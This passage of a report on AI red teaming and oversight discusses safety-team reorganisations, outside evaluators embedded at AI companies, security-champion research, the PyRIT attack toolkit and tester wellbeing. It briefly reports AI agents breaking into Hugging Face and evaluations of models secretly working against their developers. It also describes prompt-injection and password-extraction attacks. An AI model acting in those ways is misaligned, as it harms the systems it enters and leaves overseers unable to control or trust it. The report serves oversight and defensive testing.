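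Courts can bring out cases that neither side would have volunteered. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The number is an allegation, and the state has an incentive to count generously. But lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal records, including emails in which somebody accepted a risk.

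Outside assessors could also publish cases that a company would have kept quiet, if their contracts allow it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Yearly figures would be even more useful for judging how mitigations are agreed. A company could state how many serious findings its red teams reported, how many it fixed, how long the fixes took and how often an executive accepted the risk, without revealing any attacks.

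## Company reorganisations and evaluators embedded from outside

A company needs a lasting team to count its findings and fixes from year to year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reportedly broke up one of its main safety teams, and Google moved one of its own to another department. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI embedded outside assessors within their companies. Much more is publicly known about the terms of these changes than about their results.

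### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and worked out countermeasures. Its job was broader than red teaming, but it was also a central team because it dealt with all the company's models.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Senior staff had moved to existing teams, which would handle risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats in their own fields. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes the change as part of a wider restructuring. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*,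 he stayed at OpenAI to focus on self-improving AI.

OpenAI disputed the story. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

Despite the denial, both accounts describe specialists working on separate risks. They differ on whether those specialists still form one team. The three fields match the three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so each category still seems to have someone responsible for it. If all three leaders report to the head of safety, they also have a different manager from the product groups, which gives them some independence.

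Separate teams could have more trouble with a danger that spans more than one field. The US government testers who broke into ChatGPT Agent had to combine ordinary security flaws with a hidden instruction before the risk became clear. Two specialists in different teams might each have seen half of that attack and thought it harmless. But a specialist who works beside the people building the cyber defences will probably hear about changes to those defences sooner than a central team would.

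Adnkronos describes the change as one of a series. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, which studied longer-term risks, and closed its Mission Alignment unit early in 2026. Several senior people concerned with safety and ethics had also just left. Executives outside safety left too, including a chief operating officer and a chief revenue officer, according to ETV Bharat, which also reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

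It will be hard to tell from OpenAI's later record whether the change made its models safer or more dangerous. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, and OpenAI responded by pausing some training and expanding its monitoring. If it has fewer incidents next year, those measures could be the reason rather than the change.

### Google's responsibility team leaves DeepMind

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs team in early September. The move would bring them closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) describes the team's members as specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear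 threats.

Some people inside Google feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about access to unfinished models. Assessors in the laboratory can ask a colleague for one, but those in another department may have to send a formal request and wait. By the time the model arrives, the developers may have moved on to a newer version.

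There is a reasonable case for moving assessors out of the laboratory whose models they assess. The Navy red team that the Defense Science Board admired also answered to an outside official, but it kept its access, funding and freedom to criticise. Google's team would need the same guarantees to benefit from its move. Its new department also has an interest in the findings, so the team may now face pressure from lobbyists instead of developers. A report that a Gemini model could help a terrorist would be awkward for colleagues trying to persuade a government that regulation is unnecessary.

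OpenAI reportedly distributed a central team among specialist groups, while Google moved a team further from the developers. Two leading companies would be less likely to make such different changes at almost the same time if good evidence favoured one arrangement. They may also have had motives unrelated to safety. OpenAI, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public. To find out how either change affected safety, an outsider would need to know how long assessors waited for access before and after it, how many serious problems they found, and how many of those the developers fixed.

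### Six days inside OpenAI

Outside assessors have a separate employer, so a company's reorganisation may affect them less. Until recently, however, they mostly tested models and saw little of the company. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers as informal. The companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing power, but had not formally committed to continuing this. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams examining deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. These teams chose their own methods, but they were still studying what the model could do.

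Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days there and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

The investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' results often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators needed more time or more people. More access would not have solved this problem, and might have made it worse by giving them more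 material to analyse.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, calls this "not exactly a complete study". The criticism is fair, but the investigators had already acknowledged the weakness, and readers could allow for it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The table sets them beside the Hugging Face investigation.

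| Assessor and company | People and time | What they examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | The Hugging Face break-in | Published their findings in August |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops and office space | Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | Their own assessments, with narrow redactions |
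| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty at Anthropic | At an early stage | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | Less than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
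| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests of its models after training | Results on released models, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | A report to come |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Specialists working inside the company | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

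Among outside evaluators, METR has the widest access, at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. An assessor can then learn about a problem from a chance conversation, as an embedded red teamer might.

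Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. METR has already criticised the company in public. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said that an Anthropic risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. The review came before METR had employee-level access, so it doesn't show how METR will behave after months in Anthropic's offices.

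METR is the only assessor with these rights so far. CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may dispute. The third adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access after the current review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, also has more limited rights than METR.

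Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that big banks get whole teams of inspectors, who rotate and follow decades of established practice. He expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives. The Hugging Face investigators' experience supports that expectation. Rotation would also help because an inspector who moves on after a year has less time to adopt the company's assumptions.

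At OpenAI, Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it if they did. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the evidence OpenAI will supply, including code, training data, reinforcement learning records and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance which models and periods the assessment covers. OpenAI can also withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

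Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but an engineer may hesitate to mention the monitor if doing so is likely to lead to a formal request to the company.

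Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published detailed terms for its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and safety case documents. They can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure is a useful safeguard because readers usually can't tell whether an assessor found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

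The terms also seriously restrict Transluce by barring it from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's employees use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers at the time, so the public might not learn what Transluce discovered about a similar model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act.

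Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a significant say over what assessors could publish, because they feared the findings would expose trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The worry is reasonable, since the details that explain why a model misbehaves may be the same ones a competitor would like to copy.

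### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September, after Anthropic said it would embed outside evaluators, Sam Altman pledged to give OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of that. Critics object to the limits on conversations and internal messages, and to the narrow scope of each project. thezvi welcomes the four assessments but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

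Some of the evidence for the critics' view comes from the participants. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. According to Mother Jones, METR said in that proposal that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR will be free to set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. The two organisations are still negotiating the scope of a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

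Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected. They had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, and they see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's commitment. They think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Altman had already made the promise in public, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

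The three knew the company from the inside but had just lost their jobs there. thezvi reports that OpenAI dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but he worries about their effect on others. An employee who remembers them may say less to an assessor, even when the rules permit the conversation.

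Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company has given assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI also argues that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it can help establish them by sharing what it learns. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord it signed in September, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls. thezvi thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord, but finds it telling that OpenAI cited this weaker commitment instead of Altman's pledge.

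OpenAI has not yet provided employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the term. It may still do so, since it describes these agreements as a first phase and has told Transluce that it intends to allow broader access in 2027. Anthropic has come closer, but only with one assessor, METR, which still cannot see the design of the models.

### Who pays, and who chooses

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own assessors, so an assessor that hopes to be invited to the next phase has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it isn't paid. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for a company with secrets to protect, but they could also be a pretext for excluding a known critic.

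Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one of the threats to independence that Koivula and Tlaie describe. OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends equipment and desks, but none of this is income for Transluce's staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. A long enough gap before an assessor may join the company would address another threat Koivula and Tlaie describe, the assessor's hope of a job there.

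Goodfire's position is more commercial. The company sells tools for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which cites a report in The Information, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026 for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers declined because they expected to earn more in the long run by staying independent and selling to several developers. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

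A company with these interests would be a questionable auditor of OpenAI. But Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour during training, which thezvi compares to contract work. Goodfire is therefore closer to an embedded red team, or even a blue team, than to an outside inspector. It may be very useful in that role, as long as nobody cites its presence as evidence of independent oversight.

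### From findings to fixes

None of the assessors appears to have the power to make a company fix anything. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, but its published terms do not oblige OpenAI to fix problems Transluce finds. In September, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors. One of them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, is that developers should have time to fix problems before the findings are published. Such delays are normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. The prospect of publication also gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw.

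METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring during its three-week test in March. Outsiders do not appear to have publicly verified a fix there or under any of the later arrangements. In the email assistant example, this would be like an outside tester reporting the scammer's link and then taking the product manager's word that it no longer appears. An agreement could require the company to let the same assessor repeat the attack, try new variations of it, and publish the result.

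Embedded outside evaluators join earlier than most of their predecessors. Some evaluators argue that a review just before release misses behaviour that arises in training or internal use, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains. Apollo will study both training and internal use at OpenAI, while METR's first assessment there covers a single training run. Nobody yet knows whether they will find more than a well-run internal team, whether their access will expand, or whether the companies will accept criticism that threatens a launch. Even a critical report from the first pilots would be weak evidence about the typical developer, because companies that volunteer for this scrutiny may well be more careful than those that don't.

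The assessment most relevant to how companies agree mitigations is still being planned. Transluce intends to return to OpenAI for about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how safety test results affect the decision to release a model. An outsider with that evidence could compare what the testers reported with what the executives decided, including in cases that neither side would have made public.

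## Evidence on keeping a community of practice going

Some of OpenAI's outside assessors will stay for only a few weeks or months. Employees stay longer, but they also change teams and resign. A tester who leaves takes away much of what they know about attacking a product, unless a colleague has learned it.

In their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger used the term "community of practice" for people who share a craft and learn it from each other by doing it. Newcomers start with small but real tasks alongside experienced members, move on to harder ones, and eventually become the people others consult. They also change the craft by adding their own methods and tools.

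Red teamers spread across a company's product groups could form such a community through a few ordinary practices:

- a shared store of findings, where a tester new to the email assistant can look up last year's attack through calendar invitations
- common tools, so that testers on different products can repeat each other's attacks
- regular case reviews, where testers and engineers discuss a failure and its fix
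- training in which newcomers attack a real product beside an experienced tester
- a contact in each product team, who warns the red team when the design is about to change.

Research on AI red teams covers the tools and the strain on the testers. A company has to look mainly to software security and AI ethics for evidence on whether a community of practice takes hold and lasts. The work in those fields is similar to AI red teaming but not the same.

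### Eight months in a software team

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers began to take security seriously. One of the researchers, a doctoral student in computer science, worked as a software engineer at an American company three days a week for eight months. His team had five software engineers and made two security-related products. About two months before he arrived, management had told the team to adopt a secure development process.

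This order had little effect for the first three months. Two engineers worked through compliance checklists on their own, outside the team's normal plan, and the team called this work "burning cycles". One of the two, the team's security specialist, complained that the effort was leading nowhere.

He then began mapping how someone could attack the team's own products, and showed his colleagues the results. He also invited everyone to meetings where each engineer scored the risk of every flaw and had to explain any score that differed from the others'. When one engineer tried to move on by adopting the majority's score, the lead engineer insisted on a reason.

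The team held three of these meetings. It recorded 15 flaws that were not on the checklists, approved work on eight and scheduled six. Without being told to, engineers also started adding checks on what users type into the products, and one raised a possible weakness in another team's application.

Tuladhar and colleagues attribute the change to engineers applying security knowledge to the code they were already working on. The specialist also learned from the meetings. After more than a year and a half in the team, he still didn't know the products well enough for all his proposals to work. On the email project, a similar meeting might reveal that one engineer rates the scammer's link as a minor risk because she thinks the filter removes hidden text, while another engineer knows it doesn't.

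The team still put other work ahead of security. At one planning meeting, after the team had scheduled a few security fixes, the lead engineer suggested adding "some real tickets". Urgent customer requests later displaced two of the fixes.

The study had no comparison team, and the researcher took part in the work he was studying. He found one of the flaws himself and helped build demonstration attacks, so this team had an extra security expert that most teams lack. Eight months is also too short to show whether the new habits would last after the specialist left.

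In one exchange about a script that a former employee had written, the lead engineer admitted to having "no idea how that script works", though the support engineers still used it. A red team could similarly inherit a test of the email filter and keep running it before every launch, long after scammers had stopped using the attack it imitates. The store of findings should therefore record why each test exists as well as how to run it.

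### Security champions

The security specialist in that team was close to what software companies call a security champion, a developer who also looks after security within their own team. Interviewees in *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) describe the champion as the first person developers ask about security and the developers' link to the security experts. One interviewee, who trains champions, said the basic course takes only a few days but champions have to keep learning afterwards. An AI red team's contacts would probably need refreshers more often, because the models and the attacks change quickly.

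Champions are useful mainly because they are insiders. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on combining development, security and operations, suggests that programmers are less likely to see a champion as an outsider who is holding up their work. But a champion, like an embedded red teamer, is only weakly independent of the team. The email team's contact could explain a finding to the engineers, or tell the red team that the assistant will soon be able to read calendars, while someone else judges whether the product is safe.

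Appointing champions does not guarantee results. Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company after each got a security champion. They measured the teams' security practices against a standard scale and held 15 interviews. Adoption varied widely between teams, as did the champions' knowledge and commitment. The champions all felt unsupported by both management and the company's security experts.

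In a larger study, *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 73 champions at Visma, a Norwegian software company, and interviewed 11 people. They found that volunteers and people assigned the role by their managers had different motives and described their tasks differently. They also found difficulties with introducing champions to the role, training them and communicating with them. Like the study by Gutfleisch and colleagues, this one covers a single company, and its survey may have missed champions who had already given up the role.

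There is far more advice on running security champion programmes than research to support it. In their systematic review, *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams*, Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2023) found 11 primary studies, from which they drew up 14 steps and 32 actions for setting up a programme.

Practitioners mostly attribute the decline of programmes to a lack of time and management support. A case study in OWASP's *Security Champions* guide, by someone who ran a programme for four years in a company with more than 15 development teams, names time and budget as the biggest worries at the start. SAFECode's *Building Secure Software It Takes a Champion* warns that informal arrangements with a few willing developers usually struggle or fail, because managers don't know about them and the developers get no reward. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security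 Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* blames vague duties that keep growing until champions lose interest. It recommends a narrow role with an agreed amount of time, a workload review once or twice a year, and an easy way for champions to step down.

These opinions carry less weight than the two company studies, but they are consistent with what the champions told Gutfleisch and colleagues, and most of the advice is cheap for a company to follow. For the email team, it could mean giving the contact half a day a week for red-team work and removing half a day of other work.

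Champions may also fail because the company asks them to promote rules that don't work. *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) analysed 608 employees' answers about security dilemmas at one large company. Attitudes to the rules varied greatly, both across the company and between divisions. Becker and colleagues conclude that a company needs several kinds of champion, including people who question rules or find ways around them, and that champions should pass colleagues' objections up to the people who write the rules. They did not test such a programme, but an email engineer who keeps bypassing a slow red-team check may be able to help explain why it is slow.

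### Reorganisations and unrewarded work

AI ethics teams, often called "responsible AI" teams, have had similar trouble getting support. Ren and colleagues review this research in their study of red teamers and report that Ali and colleagues (2023) identified three obstacles to turning a company's ethical policies into practice: product launches take priority, ethics is hard to express in the metrics companies use to judge work, and reorganisations disrupt institutional memory and important relationships.

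Institutional memory is the knowledge that stays in an organisation after the people who learned it have moved on. A database can preserve part of it, but the software engineers in Tuladhar and colleagues' study often relied on each other instead. One said he normally asked a particular network engineer before reading the documentation, because that engineer knew the answer "99% of the time". A reorganisation could separate those two people even if it kept every document. OpenAI and Google both reportedly moved safety specialists in the summer of 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how much knowledge of this kind either company lost.

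Deng and colleagues, as summarised by Ren and colleagues, found that people working on AI fairness often have to do "bridging work" between colleagues in different roles who understand a problem differently. Managers often fail to recognise responsible-AI work, which can lead to strain and burnout. The contact in the email team would do a lot of bridging work, such as turning a tester's report into a task for the filter engineers. If promotion depends only on shipping features, an engineer has good reason to avoid the job or put little effort into it.

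Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners can build fairness checks into reviews that a company already requires, such as privacy assessments. A red team could similarly add a question to the privacy review for every new feature, asking whether the assistant will read a new kind of message. The question would probably remain after a reorganisation, because someone would still have to complete the review. This is an inference from findings about ethics teams, and answering the question can easily become a formality.

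### PyRIT as a shared toolkit

Evidence about shared tools comes from AI red teaming itself. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source toolkit that Microsoft's AI red team used to test Phi-3 and many other systems. The toolkit began as one-off scripts, which the team gradually turned into reusable parts. The table lists the six parts alongside the work they leave to people, some of which is inferred.

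| Part | What it does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stores each exchange, including the request before and after any disguise | Decide which exchanges amount to a finding |
| Datasets | Supplies prompts and attack templates | Add new ones and remove those that no longer matter |
| Converters | Rephrase, translate or encode a prompt | Judge which disguises a real attacker would use |
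| Targets | Deliver the prompt to a model, or by email to a product that will read it | Obtain access and permission |
| Scorers | Grade responses as true or false, on a scale or by category | Define a failure and check the grades |
| Orchestrators | Combine the other parts into an attack, sometimes over many turns | Set the goal |

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a practice chatbot that guards a password and becomes harder to trick over ten levels. A language model wrote the attacks, and PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels. People had first written the goal, the connection to the chatbot and the scorers that recognised a password. Testing the email assistant would take similar work, which the next tester could reuse.

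The toolkit can also preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost. The Microsoft team included, with permission, some attack templates from a public website that has since gone offline. Testers can export their conversations or keep them in a central database, where a newcomer could read the messages that worked against the email assistant.

The company should store the conversation behind each finding with the fix the engineers chose and the signed record of the remaining risk. It should restrict access to these records, because scammers could use the working attacks and developers could see the held-out prompts.

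Lopez Munoz and colleagues show that a red team can build and use such a toolkit, but they don't measure whether it helps newcomers learn faster or a team recover after an experienced member leaves. A tester who runs the stored attacks without understanding them would be in the same position as the engineers with the inherited script.

### The strain on testers

A community of practice also needs its experienced members to stay. Ren and colleagues found that companies often give red teaming to people with little status, and the work itself can be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red teaming from content moderation, in which people review harmful material that others have made. A red teamer has to pose as someone who wants such material, persuade a model to produce it, record the result and start again.

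Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from red teamers, but they cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which some red teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (lasting guilt or shame over acts that violate a person's own values). They felt worse about themselves as they became better at red teaming. But red teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. The effects probably depend on the material and the working conditions, so neither result shows how common serious distress is.

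Research on similar activities gives some reason for concern. In a virtual reality experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, as a chatbot does.

Pendse and colleagues looked for protective measures in other professions whose members deal with disturbing material.

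| Profession | Practice | Possible version for red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Step out of a role deliberately and discuss how it felt | Use a separate account for attacks, and hold group discussions afterwards |
| Therapists and social workers | Vary the cases each person handles | Rotate testers between different projects |
| Conflict photographers | Learn their own warning signs and limit exposure | Watch for changes in sleep, mood or drinking, and take breaks from the material |
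| Journalists | Have a colleague who knows the culture and can direct people to help | Employ current or former red teamers part-time in this role |

These suggestions are plausible, but none of the research that Pendse and colleagues cite tested them on red teamers. Rotation also has a drawback for an embedded team. The security specialist in Tuladhar and colleagues' study still had gaps in his knowledge of the products after more than a year and a half, so a tester who changes products every few months may never learn one properly. A company could instead keep each tester on one product and rotate the kind of harm they test for. The email assistant's tester, for example, might spend one month on abusive messages and the next on data theft.

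Companies sometimes offer professional red teamers counselling through an employee assistance programme, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*. But stigma and a shortage of therapists can keep people from getting help. Monitoring testers' wellbeing can also turn into surveillance, and an employer that discovers serious harm increases its legal liability, which gives it a reason not to look. The paper suggests support from people in similar roles may be one of the most effective measures. Case reviews could provide some of this support, although testers may speak more freely about nightmares if their managers aren't present.

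Automated attackers could spare people some of the worst material. The same paper warns that automation may also make the remaining human work less visible and reduce funding for the people who do it. A company that replaces eight of ten testers with software might easily forget that the other two still read the most disturbing outputs.

### Networks beyond one company

A product group with a single red teamer can't offer much peer support, and many testers are contractors or volunteers. Pendse and colleagues point out that confidentiality agreements usually cover the flaws testers find but may not cover how the work made them feel. Testers from competing companies could discuss the strain with each other if they check their contracts first.

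Pendse and colleagues propose a professional body modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. It could negotiate minimum time for debriefing, help contractors get health insurance and hold conferences on methods. This is only a proposal, and contractors who depend on a few large AI companies for work may be reluctant to organise.

Existing networks have narrower purposes. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, which Pendse and colleagues listed as an example in 2025, brings in outside experts from different fields for particular projects. Their listing does not show whether the network is still active in late 2026. If members of such a network meet only when the company needs them, even an active one may be more a pool of testers than a community of practice. Companies also rarely tell outside consultants what became of their findings, as Singh and colleagues reported, so members have little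 chance to learn which of their reports were useful.

PyRIT's contributors form a looser network, but they can see and build on each other's work. By July 2024, 266 people or groups had copied the code on the software-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft's team said it had accepted every outside contribution, including attack methods from a partnership with Stanford. The number of copies reflects interest at one moment rather than continuing activity. Contributors also share techniques but not companies' confidential findings. A tester who moves to another company can keep using PyRIT techniques but has to leave the history of the email assistant's failures with someone who knows how to use it.
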